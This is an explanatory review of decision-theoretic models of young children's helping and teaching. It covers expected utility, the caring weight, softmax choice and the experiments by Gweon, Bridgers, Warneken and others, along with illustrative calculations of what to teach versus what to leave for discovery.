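# When children help, teach or let others learn: decision-theoretic models and what they imply for assistants

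## What does it mean to treat helping as a choice?

When a person cannot do something, someone else can do it for them, teach them how, or leave them to work it out. Psychologists who study helping in early childhood long asked mainly whether young children help at all. Researchers have more recently used decision theory, the study of how to choose among actions with benefits, drawbacks and uncertain results, to ask how children decide what kind of help to give. Parents, teachers and, more recently, AI assistants face the same decision.

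*Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping* (Bridgers and Gweon, 2018) describes an experiment that illustrates most of the problem. Bridgers, Altman and Gweon ran it in 2017 with two- and three-year-olds. An actor picks up a toy with a yellow button that plays music and a red button that does nothing. She presses the red button, hears no music and asks the child beside her for help. The child, who is the helper, already knows how the toy works, but the actor, who is the learner, does not.

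The child could give direct help by pressing the yellow button, and the woman would get her music at once. The child could instead give instruction, by showing or telling her that the music is on the yellow side. Or the child could leave her to exploration, letting her try to find out for herself how the toy works. Holding back is as much a choice as the other two, and it is sometimes the kind thing to do.

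### Utility and the caring weight

Decision theorists compare actions by their utility, which is an action's rewards minus its costs for a given person. If the music is worth 5 to the woman and turning the toy over costs her 1, then turning it over has a utility of 4 for her. The units are arbitrary, and a cost can be time, effort, attention or damage to one's reputation. When the outcome is uncertain, they compare expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If the woman has a 60% chance of finding the yellow button on her own, and searching costs her 1 whether or not she finds it, then her expected utility from exploring is 0.6 × 5 − 1, or 2.

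The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when there is a 60% chance of rain. If staying dry without an umbrella is worth 10, staying dry with one 5 and getting wet 0, taking the umbrella has the higher expected value, 5 against 4. If the values are instead 8, 4 and 2, in the same order, leaving it at home has the higher expected value, 4.4 against 4. So knowing only that a child would rather see a friend succeed than fail is not enough to predict what the child will do.

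Expected utility theory does not assume selfishness, and a helper's utility can include someone else's. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), wrote this down in a form that later work has kept:

helper's utility = caring weight × learner's expected utility − helper's own cost

The caring weight measures how much the helper cares about the learner. Suppose fetching a different toy lowers the child's own utility by 2 and raises the woman's expected utility by 3. With a caring weight of 1, fetching it is worth (1 × 3) − 2 = 1 to the child, so the child fetches it. With a weight of 0.5, it is worth (0.5 × 3) − 2 = −0.5, so the child doesn't. A negative weight describes a hinderer, who gains when the other person loses.

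Ullman and colleagues built the formula to explain how people recognise helping. They showed 20 adults short clips of two shapes moving through a maze and asked whether the larger shape was helping the smaller one, hindering it or heading for an object of its own. Their model's predictions correlated with the adults' judgments at 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering. This is good evidence about how adults interpret other people's help, but the study did not test how people give help themselves.

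In *Prosocial decisions in naturalistic helping scenarios are predicted by cost-benefit tradeoffs*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) asked 215 American adults how likely they would be to help in everyday situations, such as when a shopper cannot reach a can on the top shelf. A weighted sum of benefit and cost, plus a fixed personal leaning towards helping, predicted their answers. However, the benefit term combined the helper's gains with the other person's, so the result supports a weighted sum in general more than the caring weight in particular. The participants also only imagined helping.

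Evidence is mixed on whether children help less when helping takes effort or loses them a reward. Bridgers and Gweon cite work by Sommerville and colleagues (2018) in which toddlers helped less when they had to carry something heavy. But in *Direct cost does not impact on young children's spontaneous helping behavior*, Nielsen, Gigante and Collier-Baker (2014) gave 45 four-year-olds the chance to help an adult get a reward out of a box, and told some of them that they would lose the reward by helping. The researchers expected these children to help less, but they did not. The formula can explain this result with either a large caring weight or a reward that the children did not much want. This flexibility is a weakness, because a modeller who picks the weight after seeing the choices can fit almost any choice.

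The caring weight is also hard to interpret. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if utilities express only a person's own preferences, there is no clear way to compare one person's utility with another's. Doubling all the learner's utilities and halving the caring weight would leave the helper's choices unchanged. A weight of 0.7 therefore means little until we compare it with the same child's weight for someone else, on the same scale. Tadeg Quillien, who studies how people value one another and calls this kind of weight a "welfare-tradeoff ratio", adds that one number is enough only in simple experiments. A fuller model would need others, such as one for how strongly a person reacts to changes in how much they must give up to help.

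### From utilities to choices

Nobody picks the best option every time. A model that predicted perfect choices would fail at the first child who got distracted, so modellers turn utilities into probabilities, usually with the softmax rule:

probability of option A = exp(s × utility of A) ÷ the sum of exp(s × utility) over all the options

Here exp is the exponential function and s is the sensitivity, which measures how closely choices follow utilities. If two options have utilities of 3 and 1 and the sensitivity is 1, the exponentials are about 20.1 and 2.7, so the helper chooses the better option about 88% of the time (20.1 out of 22.8). At a sensitivity of 0, the helper is equally likely to choose either option, and at 3, the helper chooses the better one more than 99% of the time. For a given sensitivity, only the difference between the utilities matters, so utilities of 13 and 11 also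 give 88%.

The rule is much older than its use with children. *Abstract Formulation of the SEU Sensitivity Model* traces it to work by Luce in 1959 and McFadden in 1974, and physicists know the same formula as the Boltzmann distribution. It appeals to developmental psychologists because it gives graded predictions. If two ways of helping are nearly equally good, children should split between them, and if one is far better, most children should choose it. The drawback is that the sensitivity parameter also reflects everything the modeller left out, including boredom, misunderstanding and real differences between children.

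### Reading wants and abilities from costs

A helper who cares about the learner's utility needs to know something about it, but cannot observe the learner's costs and rewards directly. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) proposed that, from early childhood, people assume others choose actions whose rewards exceed their costs. They can use this assumption to predict what a friend will do if they know what the friend wants and finds hard, or to infer those wants and difficulties from what the friend did.

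The backward step uses Bayes' rule, which weights each explanation by how likely it made the observed action. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a girl likes a toy a lot (a reward of 5) or a little (a reward of 2). She climbs to get it, and the effort subtracts 3 from the reward. Climbing was therefore worth 2 to her if she likes the toy a lot and −1 if she likes it a little, while staying put was worth 0. With a sensitivity of 1, the softmax rule gives her an 88% chance of climbing in the first case and 27% in the second. The observer should now be about 77% confident that she likes the toy a lot. If the toy had been within reach and taken no effort to get, seeing her take it would have raised that confidence only from 50% to 53%. An observer therefore learns more about what a child wants when she makes an effort to get it, but learns more from a refusal when accepting would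 have been easy. A child who turns down a biscuit within reach probably does not want it, while a child who will not climb for one may simply find climbing hard.

Children make inferences of this kind. In *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action* (2015), Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues showed five-year-olds a puppet that chose crackers when crackers and cookies were equally far away, and cookies when the cookies were closer. The children concluded that the puppet preferred crackers, even though it had picked each treat once. In a second experiment, the cookies sat on a low box and the crackers on a high one. One puppet preferred crackers and the other liked the two treats equally, but both puppets took the cookies. When asked which puppet could not climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

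Ten-month-olds already judge how much someone values a goal by how steep a hill that person will climb to reach it, according to research summarised in *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks*.

Two extensions matter for helping. The first is that people act on the costs and rewards they expect, and those expectations may be wrong. Four-year-olds watched two puppets pick the same unfamiliar fruit, and when one then said "yuck", they understood that it was the one that had never seen the fruit before. A learner who presses the wrong button likewise expects a reward that will not come. The second is that observers can estimate the caring weight. When two puppets both refused to help with a toy, two-year-olds judged the less competent one nicer. Helping would have been easy for the competent puppet, so its refusal suggests a small caring weight.

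### Inferring the goal and inferring the means

A person may want to help and know what someone else wants, yet still not help. Bridgers and Gweon say a helper must make two kinds of inference. Goal-inference is working out what the other person is trying to do, and means-inference is working out what went wrong, what would fix it, and whether the helper is able and allowed to do it. They based this distinction partly on a reexamination of a famous experiment.

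Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, tested 24 infants aged 18 months on ten tasks. Each infant saw five tasks in which an adult had a problem and five in a control version without one, so 12 infants saw each version of a task. In one task, for example, the adult dropped a marker and reached for it without success, while in the control version the adult threw it down on purpose. In six of the ten tasks, the infants did the helpful thing more often when the adult had a problem, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. 84% of the helpful acts came within the first ten seconds, before the adult had looked at the infant or spoken.

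In the other four tasks, the two versions did not differ reliably. Warneken and Tomasello suggested that an outstretched arm makes both the goal and the way to help obvious, which would explain why the reaching tasks drew the most help. Bridgers and Gweon develop the point about knowing how to help. They argue that the goal was clear in three of the four tasks where infants did not reliably help, and they compare each of the three with a task of the same type in which infants did help.

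| Type of problem | Infants helped | Infants did not | What may explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object out of reach | Marker: the adult reaches for a dropped marker | Cap: the adult reaches for his own cap | The cap was his personal property, so infants may have doubted that they could touch it |
| Obstacle in the way | Cabinet: the adult, hands full, bumps into closed doors | Chair: the adult cannot sit because a bottle is on the seat | Infants had opened the cabinet doors beforehand, but had never cleared the chair |
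| Wrong method | Flap: the adult gropes through a small hole, unaware of a flap in the box | Rake: the adult reaches for blocks inside a tall box | Infants had lifted the flap themselves, but had only watched someone use the rake |

The fourth failure, in a task with clips on a board, seems to relate to what infants took the goal to be. They placed the loose clips on the board in both versions, perhaps because the row already there suggested that the rest belonged with it. An unclear goal may also have lowered the rate of help in the cabinet task, since an adult who bumps into cabinet doors might only be trying to get past.

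Bridgers and Gweon rightly call these comparisons speculative. The paired tasks differ in more than one respect, and with 12 infants per version, a real difference could easily go undetected. In *Deciding how to help*, a commentary on their article, Todd Gureckis suggests that infants in the cabinet task may have been copying something they had seen adults do. Infants opened the doors less often in the control version, where the adult did not need them open, which counts against the simplest form of this explanation. It remains unclear whether the means infants lacked in the failed tasks was know-how, confidence or permission.

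The musical toy experiment gives firmer evidence because the woman always said she wanted music, and the experimenters varied only the reason she couldn't get it. When she had pressed the red button, children turned the toy over to the yellow one. When she had pressed the yellow button and still heard nothing, which meant the toy was broken, they brought her a different toy. Two- and three-year-olds fitted their help to a cause they had learned about minutes earlier. Direct help and instruction were hard to separate, because children often pointed, made eye contact or explained the problem, saying things like "This button has no music."

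These two kinds of inference supply two of the terms in the helper's formula. Inferring the goal gives the learner's reward, and diagnosing the problem gives the probability that a particular action will fix it. The helper's cost depends on their own strength, skill and permission to act. A child who cares a great deal may still do nothing because of any one of these terms, so a low rate of helping is weak evidence of low concern. Gureckis wonders whether the separate steps are needed, since a helper could plan whichever actions bring the highest utility, with the other person's welfare counted in. The two views are nearly equivalent mathematically, but a child's mistake would be traced to a faulty diagnosis under the first and a poor plan under the second.

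### What such a model claims

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three uses of expected utility theory: prescribing how people should choose, describing how they do choose, and predicting their choices without getting the mental process right. Models of children's helping are used mainly in the third way. They predict that when a task becomes harder for the learner, or its result more rewarding, children's choices should shift in a particular direction and by roughly a particular amount. They do not require children to calculate expected utilities. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues make the same point about the naive utility calculus, which they compare to intuitive physics, a simplified theory that still gives good predictions in daily life.

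They also stress that the calculus describes how people think others act, which may differ from how people actually act. A model of helping usually describes both, assuming that the child's own choice responds to utilities and that the child understands the learner's utilities. Evidence for one assumption does not establish the other, because a child might see which action would help most and still do something else.

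A good fit is also weak evidence for a model until the model has been compared with simpler rules. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) makes this comparison for AI systems. It compares models that infer what the learner knows with models that follow rules of thumb and models that calculate utilities without representing a learner. All of them used softmax to turn utilities into choices, so the comparison depended on what went into the utilities.

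The main published model of children's choices covers only part of the decision the child with the musical toy faced. In *Children consider others' expected costs and rewards when deciding what to teach*, Bridgers, Jara-Ettinger and Gweon (2016) modelled which of two toys a child will teach someone to use. Bridgers's 2020 thesis, *Social reasoning in action*, presents the developed version as a choice between what to teach and what to let learners discover. The model does not include the option of working the toy for the learner. No published model appears to compare direct help, instruction and holding back, so any three-way comparison has to be pieced together from separate parts.

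## Do young children see helping as making another person's task easier?

In the helper's formula, the learner's expected utility is part of the helper's own. Someone who understands help this way should count any action that raises another person's rewards or lowers their costs as help, even if that person could have managed alone. They should also see some help as more valuable than other help. The experiment with the musical toy cannot show whether children think this way, because the woman got no music unless the child chose the right remedy. A child who only wanted her to succeed would have acted just like one who wanted to save her effort.

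*Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues, 2025) used paths of different lengths to separate success from effort. The animations don't involve learning, but the character who gets help takes the learner's place in the formula, and a longer path takes it more effort.

### What infants expect a helper to do

In the animations for infants, a yellow circle heads for a strawberry behind a wall. When the circle is alone, it makes a long detour. When a green square is there, the square clears an opening and the circle takes the short way. The researchers showed 12-month-olds eight such scenes and then two test scenes. They timed how long the infants looked at each test scene, since infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect.

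Three experiments each tested 24 infants. In Experiment 1A, doors blocked both a shorter and a longer path, and the square could reach either door equally easily. Infants looked for 17.8 seconds on average when the square opened the shorter path and 20.8 seconds when it opened the longer one. In Experiment 1B, they looked for 16.4 seconds when the square moved an obstacle in the circle's way and 15.9 seconds when it moved one that made no difference to the circle. In Experiment 1C, the square always helped, and infants looked for 10.0 seconds when the circle went straight to the strawberry and 17.3 seconds when it made a pointless detour.

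The researchers summarised each result with a Bayes factor, which here is how many times more likely the data are if infants look longer at the unexpected scene than if they do not. The factor for Experiment 1A was 0.54, which is hardly evidence either way. For Experiment 1B it was 0.11, so the data were about nine times more likely if there was no difference. For Experiment 1C it was 323.59, which is strong evidence that the detour surprised the infants. They understood that the circle was trying to reach the strawberry and should do so efficiently, but they did not seem to expect the square to shorten the trip.

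Looking times can reveal some of infants' expectations about help, but they can miss others. Infants often look equally long at helping and hindering even when they later reach for the helper. Pepe, Woo and colleagues, in *Helping and hindering guide infants' expectations about future behavior* (2025), showed 104 infants aged 14 and 15 months a character struggling to push a boulder uphill. One bystander pushed it up and another pushed it back down. Later, a wall blocked the same character's way to a platform, and infants looked longer when the former hinderer moved the wall than when the former helper did. When a new character needed the wall moved, their looking times did not differ. In the formula's terms, the infants seem to have inferred a caring weight towards one particular character rather than a general kindness.

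These infants were two or three months older than those in the 2025 experiments, and they saw a hinderer as well as a helper. The need for help also differed, because the wall blocked the character from its goal, whereas the circle in Experiment 1B could reach the strawberry by itself, only more slowly. Infants may therefore understand that help can make success possible before they understand that it can make success easier.

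### What toddlers like in a helper

Results with slightly older children look more favourable to the utility account. In *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks*, Woo, Liu and colleagues report three experiments with 94 toddlers aged 16 months. In the first, one character tried to push a boulder up a steep hill and another tried to push one up a shallow hill. One helper always assisted on the steep hill and another on the shallow hill. An experimenter then held up paper versions of the two helpers and asked "Who do you like?", and 15 of 20 toddlers reached for the one that had helped on the steep hill.

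The researchers ran a second experiment over video calls to test whether toddlers simply liked a character that took on hard work. They measured how long toddlers looked at each helper during a 30-second choice test. Toddlers again favoured the helper on the steep hill, by 13.8 seconds to 10.7. In a comparison group, the same characters pushed boulders up the same hills but nobody was trying to climb them, and the preference disappeared (11.7 seconds to 12.6). In the third experiment, both hills were equally steep, but one climber had earlier proved weaker. Toddlers looked longer at the helper that assisted the weaker climber, by 14.2 seconds to 10.5.

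The third experiment also addresses another explanation, that toddlers thought the climber on the steep hill must badly want to reach the top and so had more to gain. Because the hills in this experiment were equal, toddlers had no reason to think one climber wanted to reach the top more than the other.

These results need not conflict with those from 12-month-olds. Woo, Liu and colleagues also timed how long toddlers watched the helping itself, and in all three experiments the toddlers watched equally long whichever climber received help. They liked the helper that went to the needier climber without expecting a helper to go there. Adults can likewise admire a stranger who stops to help with a flat tyre without having expected anyone to stop. So the 12-month-olds' failure to expect effort-saving help does not show that they would have been indifferent to it.

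These preferences do not establish that toddlers understand costs. The climber on the shallow hill had already climbed a steeper one, so it arguably needed no help. Woo, Liu and colleagues accept that toddlers may have simply distinguished a climber that needed help from one that did not, without weighing how much effort help would save each. Evidence for the preference measure is also mixed. Pepe and colleagues note that several large preregistered studies, whose plans the researchers fixed in advance, failed to find that infants prefer helpers to hinderers. Woo, Liu and colleagues cite in reply a meta-analysis that did find this preference and at least 13 later studies that support it.

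### Three-year-olds as judges and as helpers

After the inconclusive infant results, Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues turned to children who could answer questions, testing 64 three-year-olds over video calls. The children saw a kobo, a round green creature that collects apples. Rocks blocked two gaps in a wall, one near the kobo and one farther away, and each child chose which rock to move. One trial had a single apple, behind the near gap, and another had an apple behind each gap. The children then watched two other kobos move rocks and said which of them had helped. One always opened a shorter path, while the other did something irrelevant in one trial and blocked the shorter path in the other trial.

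| Trial | Question to the child | Children who gave the cost-saving answer | 89% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One apple | Which rock to move | 58.7% | 47–73% |
| Two apples | Which rock to move | 45.3% | 33–57% |
| Helpful or irrelevant | Who helped | 61.4% | 51–75% |
| Helpful or hindering | Who helped | 64.1% | 54–78% |

The intervals show where the true rate probably lies, according to the researchers' statistical model. Guessing would give 50%, so the children did no better than chance at choosing the most useful help but somewhat better at saying who had helped.

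The second result is modest. When the other kobo's action was irrelevant, 33 of the 64 children first said that both had helped, and the experimenter had to press them to pick one. Only four said this when the other kobo had hindered, perhaps because a child can rule out a hinderer without thinking about path lengths. The questions about who had helped always came last, so practice may have affected the answers.

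The two halves of the experiment asked for different things, so they do not show that three-year-olds can recognise help that saves effort but do not give it. When children chose which rock to move, either choice would let the kobo reach an apple it otherwise could not reach, though one helped more. When they judged the other kobos, only one had helped at all. A child who understood help as any improvement on what someone could do alone would pass the second half and guess in the first. A proper comparison of judging with choosing would have shown children two helpers, one opening a shorter path and the other a longer one, and asked which had helped more.

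### Whom children decide to help

Older preschoolers seem to consider how hard a task is when they advise someone else. In *Preschoolers consider expected task difficulty to decide what to do* (Bennett-Pierre, Asaba and Gweon, 2018), three- to five-year-olds saw two puppets that each had to build a tower, one of 15 blocks and the other of six. A third puppet had time to help only one of them. Of 90 children, 67.8% sent it to the puppet with the bigger tower. Another 90 children saw Cookie Monster, who could open a door to his cookie by building either tower, and only 34.4% told him to build the bigger one. Adults made the same distinction more sharply, with 85.2% sending help to the puppet with the bigger tower and 6.3% telling Cookie Monster to build the bigger one.

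Both puppets could presumably have finished their towers alone, so this is better evidence than the hill experiments about whether children consider effort. A liking for big towers doesn't explain the children's choices, because it would have led them to give Cookie Monster the harder job. But they could have followed a rule such as "help whoever has more to do", which doesn't require estimating what the help is worth to anyone. Bennett-Pierre and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that the children might have chosen differently if they had needed to do the building themselves.

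Paulus (2019), in *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?*, put children in the helper's position. He gave six tasks to 101 children aged about one and a half or three and a half. Each task involved two adults who wanted the same kind of help. In one, both adults had a xylophone and both reached for a drumstick that had fallen on the floor, but one of them already had several drumsticks beside her. The adults otherwise behaved alike, so a child who preferred to help the one without drumsticks had to be responding to her need rather than to a stronger request.

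Over the six tasks, the older children helped the needy adult 88 times and the other adult 62 times, a reliable preference. The younger children helped them 30 and 40 times, which was not a reliable difference. Paulus thinks his sample was large enough to rule out low statistical power as the explanation for the younger group's result. That seems too confident, since only 20 of the 48 younger children he analysed helped anyone, and all the evidence about whom toddlers choose comes from those 20. Still, their choices did not lean towards the needy adult. His younger group averaged 19 months, three months older than the toddlers who preferred a helper that went to the needier climber. If both results hold up, children prefer helpers who respond to greater need well before they help that way themselves.

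*Competence-based helping* (Sierksma and Shutts, 2021) found a similar gap at age four, and is the clearest case because the researchers checked what the children understood. They told 128 children aged four to eight about two other children in nearby rooms, one good at a task and one not. The task was a puzzle for some participants and basketball for others. Participants could help either child by pushing a stiff lever, and each push counted as a little more help. Older children pushed more for the less competent child, while those under five helped both equally. In two smaller follow-up experiments, four-year-olds knew who needed more help and how to provide it.

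This need not contradict Paulus's study, in which three-year-olds could see who lacked a drumstick and could give the one on the floor to only one person. In the lever task, children had to infer need from a description and could help both recipients. Four-year-olds may have thought it fair to push each lever about equally often.

### What helping costs the helper

Toddlers are less likely to help when helping takes more effort. The University of Washington's *Even toddlers weigh risks, rewards when making choices* (2018) describes experiments by Jessica Sommerville and colleagues with 160 toddlers aged about 18 months. An adult building a tower across the room asked for a missing block, which the toddler had already had a chance to lift. 67% of toddlers carried it over when it was the lightest block, but only 38% did when it was the heaviest they could lift. With a four-pound block, 75%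 helped an adult who had liked the same toy as they did, compared with 57% for an adult with the opposite taste.

The softmax rule puts effort and liking on one scale. If the sensitivity is 1 and staying put is worth 0, a 67% chance of helping corresponds to a utility of about 0.7 and a 38% chance to about −0.5, so the extra weight lowers the utility of helping by about 1.2. By the same arithmetic, a shared taste in toys raises it by about 0.8. This restates the percentages rather than testing the model, but it shows how a child might carry a heavy block for someone they like and not for someone they do not.

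A heavy block may also put toddlers off because they doubt they can get it across the room, which is a matter of their chance of success more than the effort involved. Bridgers and Gweon note that toddlers become more willing to carry heavy objects as their motor skills improve. But physical strength cannot be the whole explanation. In *Toddlers' Helping Behavior Is Affected by the Effortful Costs*, Radovanovic, Solby and colleagues (2024) gave 48 children aged 21 to 36 months four tasks that varied lifting force, pushing force, number of steps or mental effort. When helping was easier, children helped more often and more readily, and in ways that put the other person's needs first. Age and how hard a child found the task each predicted helping when the effort required was high, but not when it was low.

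Nielsen and colleagues found that four-year-olds helped just as often when helping meant losing a reward. These children were older, and giving up a reward is different from lifting a weight, so a model that combines effort and lost rewards in a single term may be too simple.

In *Not So Innocent* (Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2015), a study of puppets that refuse to help, children judged the less competent puppet nicer but still preferred the more competent one. Liking someone is therefore different from thinking them nice, and "Who do you like?" is an imperfect way to find out whom children consider helpful. This makes the comparison group without climbers important in the hill experiments, because otherwise the toddlers could have been choosing out of admiration for strength.

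### Why children may judge help better than they give it

When people know what is right but don't do it, the usual explanation is that it would take effort or sacrifice. That could explain the children's choices with the stiff levers, but not with the kobo, because moving either rock took the child the same effort. Any child with a positive caring weight should therefore favour the nearer gap. Under the softmax rule, results near 50% mean that the children cared very little about the length of the kobo's walk, hardly noticed the difference, or never compared the two options.

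Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues discuss the last possibility. Some researchers think that children cannot hold two alternative futures in mind until about age four. Children need to do this to choose a rock, but to judge who helped, they only need to look back at what two characters did. Yet even infants expect characters to take efficient paths. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that young children are generally unable to compare how much effort actions take, unless the infant tasks rely on a different mental process.

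The children may instead have stopped at the first option that counted as help. Adults do something similar when they give to charity without asking how much good the money does. The setting may also have mattered, because the kobo was an animated circle and the children had no character of their own on the screen. If they imagined themselves at the far end of the wall, they may have chosen the rock that seemed closer to them.

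Parents could also be part of the reason. A parent may praise a toddler for "helping" with the laundry when the toddler has made more work, so children may hear "help" used for actions that make someone's task harder.

### Simpler explanations

Several researchers think that the utility account credits young children with too much understanding. One proposal is that infants see help as imitation, since a helper that pushes a climber uphill repeats the movement the climber was trying to make. This might explain why infants prefer helpers to hinderers, but in the hill experiments with 16-month-olds both helpers pushed upwards, so imitation cannot explain why toddlers preferred one of them. Woo and Spelke (2023) likewise concluded from four experiments with 136 infants and toddlers that infants consider the goal of the character being helped (*Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding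 of action goals to evaluate agents who help others*). Infants might instead simply associate a character with a pleasant event, but that association should carry over to a new recipient, and it did not for the infants Pepe and colleagues tested.

Paulus and others think toddlers help mainly because they enjoy doing things with people. Toddlers put laundry into a basket and then take it out again, which makes more sense as joining in than as saving anyone work. They also help more after playing back and forth with an adult. Researchers who think toddlers help out of altruism reply that two-year-olds' pupils widen when they see someone in need and narrow once that person gets help, but others think a wish to interact could also explain this. If children help chiefly to be close to people they like or admire, they should favour the competent child in the lever experiment, and no age group did.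 Paulus himself thinks the motive changes. In his view, children first help because they want company, and their concern for others' needs grows over the next few years. This fits his results better than a fixed motive of either kind.

Another proposal is that children treat help as joint work towards a shared goal. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues reject it because partners in joint work should keep their total effort down, and the three-year-olds did not move the rock that would have done so. But this choice also went against the utility account's prediction, so it gives little reason to reject one account and keep the other.

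The most serious rival explanation is that young children see helping as making success possible. It fits nearly everything infants and toddlers did in these experiments. The main evidence against it is that three-year-olds picked out the kobo that shortened a trip the green kobo could have made alone, though by a margin that barely ruled out guessing, and that preschoolers sent help to the bigger tower. The difference matters for teaching because someone left alone with a new toy will often work it out eventually. A child who thinks only about whether others can succeed therefore has little reason to teach them, while one who also thinks about how long they will take does have a reason, and a stronger one when the toy is difficult.

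## How do children decide what to teach and what to leave for the learner to discover?

A child who knows how two toys work may have time to explain only one, leaving the learner to figure out the other alone. Sophie Bridgers, Julian Jara-Ettinger and Hyowon Gweon designed the best-known study of children's teaching decisions around this choice. They presented a first version at a conference in 2016. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the full study, *Young children consider the expected utility of others' learning to decide what to teach*, online in October 2019 and in print in 2020.

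Stanford University's *Young children have intuitions of great teachers, Stanford researchers find* describes the procedure. Children aged five to seven first explored two toys on their own. Some toys had an orb that lit up in different colours, and others played music. The researchers already knew that children generally find the lights more interesting, and that changing the number of buttons and the combination that made a toy work could make it harder to work out. The two toys in a pair differed in fun, difficulty or both. An experimenter then told the child that a friend would need help learning to play with the toys later, and asked which toy the child wanted to teach.

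The woman with the musical toy had already pressed a button and failed, so children could see what had gone wrong. In this task, the friend had not touched either toy. *Social reasoning in action* describes children as having to predict what someone else would enjoy but struggle to achieve.

Across six conditions, children tended to teach the harder toy and the more fun toy. Stanford University reports the direction of these choices but no percentages, so its account does not show how strong the preference was in each condition. According to the 2016 version of *Children consider others' expected costs and rewards when deciding what to teach*, the choices fitted a model that minimises the learner's expected costs and maximises their expected rewards. Teaching the harder toy reduces the learner's costs because it spares them the longer search.

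### How much a lesson is worth

The calculation below reconstructs the model from its published descriptions. Its notation and numbers are illustrative and do not come from Bridgers and colleagues.

Suppose that instruction always works and costs the learner a little time and attention. Exploration may fail, and it costs the learner something whether or not it succeeds. If p is the learner's chance of working out a toy alone, then:

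utility of receiving instruction = reward − cost of instruction

expected utility of exploring = p × reward − cost of exploring

The child teaches the learner one toy and leaves the other for the learner to explore, so for each choice the child should add up the results from both toys. Suppose each toy is worth 5 to the learner and instruction costs 1. The learner has a 90% chance of working out the easy toy, at a cost of 1, and a 60% chance of working out the hard toy, at a cost of 2.

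The child should teach the hard toy, because that gives the friend the higher expected total. The friend then gets 5 − 1 = 4 from the hard toy and can expect 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5 from exploring the easy one, a total of 7.5. If the child teaches the easy toy instead, the friend gets 4 from that and can expect only 0.6 × 5 − 2 = 1 from exploring the hard one, a total of 5.

A shorter way to reach the same answer is to ask how much better off instruction would leave the friend than exploration, one toy at a time. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives the gain from teaching a toy:

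gain = (1 − p) × reward + cost of exploring − cost of instruction

| Toy | Chance of discovery | Cost of exploring | Reward | Gain from teaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 × 5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 |
| Hard | 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 0.4 × 5 + 2 − 1 = 3 |
| Hard and more fun | 0.6 | 2 | 10 | 0.4 × 10 + 2 − 1 = 5 |

The child should teach whichever toy has the larger gain. The difference between the first two gains is 2.5, the same as the difference between the totals of 7.5 and 5. With a sensitivity of 1, the softmax rule gives a 92% chance of teaching the hard toy. With a sensitivity of 0.3, it gives 68%, about the rate at which preschoolers sent help to the puppet with the bigger tower in the study by Bennett-Pierre and colleagues. The model therefore firmly predicts which toy most children will choose, but the exact percentage depends on the sensitivity, which researchers have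 to estimate from the children's choices.

The friend gains from instruction in two ways. Instruction removes the risk that the friend never gets the toy to work, and it usually takes the friend less effort than searching. The reward affects only the first of these. If the friend is certain to work out a toy eventually, 1 − p is zero and the reward drops out, so the total gain is the effort of exploring minus the effort of instruction. If a hard toy then takes 2 units of effort to explore and 1 to learn through instruction, the gain is 1, however rewarding the toy is.

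On this calculation, a child who is sure the friend will work out both toys has no reason to teach the more fun one. Children did prefer to teach it, so they may have thought the friend could fail. They may also have cared about something the formula omits, such as letting the friend start having fun sooner, or they may have enjoyed showing off an exciting toy.

The formula also assumes that the friend will explore the untaught toy even when exploring isn't worth the effort. Suppose the hard toy has a reward of only 3. The expected utility of exploring it is then 0.6 × 3 − 2 = −0.2, so a sensible friend will leave it alone and get nothing from it. The gain from teaching it is 3 − 1 = 2, slightly less than the 2.2 that the formula gives, because a friend who never starts doesn't waste any effort. When the friend won't explore, each extra unit of reward adds a full unit to the gain. A child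 who expects others not to try a toy therefore has more reason to care how much fun it is.

When preschoolers judge helpers, they make a comparison similar to weighing what happens with help against what would have happened without it. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Bridgers and others in which three- to five-year-olds expected a person to thank the helper who had prevented the larger loss.

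### What simpler rules predict

Children might make the same choices without calculating anything like a gain, by following a rule such as "teach the harder toy" or "teach the more fun toy". These rules and the model predict different choices for only some pairs of toys. The table uses the same illustrative numbers and a sensitivity of 1.

| Pair of toys | Gains | The model's prediction | "Teach the harder toy" | "Teach the more fun toy" |
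|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard or easy, equally fun | 3 and 0.5 | Hard toy, 92% | Hard toy | No preference |
| More fun or less fun, both hard | 5 and 3 | More fun toy, 88% | No preference | More fun toy |
| Hard and more fun, or easy and less fun | 5 and 0.5 | Hard toy, 99% | Hard toy | Hard toy |
| Hard and less fun, or easy and more fun | 3 and 1 | Hard toy, 88% | Hard toy | Easy toy |

Bridgers and colleagues used pairs of toys that differed only in fun or only in difficulty. Children tended to choose the more fun toy when difficulty was equal and the harder toy when fun was equal, so neither a rule based only on fun nor one based only on difficulty can explain the choices of the whole group. The third kind of pair doesn't help test these rules, because everyone should choose the same toy under either one.

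Combinations of the two rules are harder to exclude. If half of the children always teach the harder toy and the other half always teach the more fun one, 75% of the group will choose the hard toy in the first pair and 75% will choose the more fun toy in the second. The group will appear to weigh both considerations although no child does. The fourth pair helps distinguish this mixed group from the model, because the group would split evenly while the model predicts a preference for the hard toy. But the model would predict a preference for the easy toy if the toys differed only slightly in difficulty and greatly in fun.

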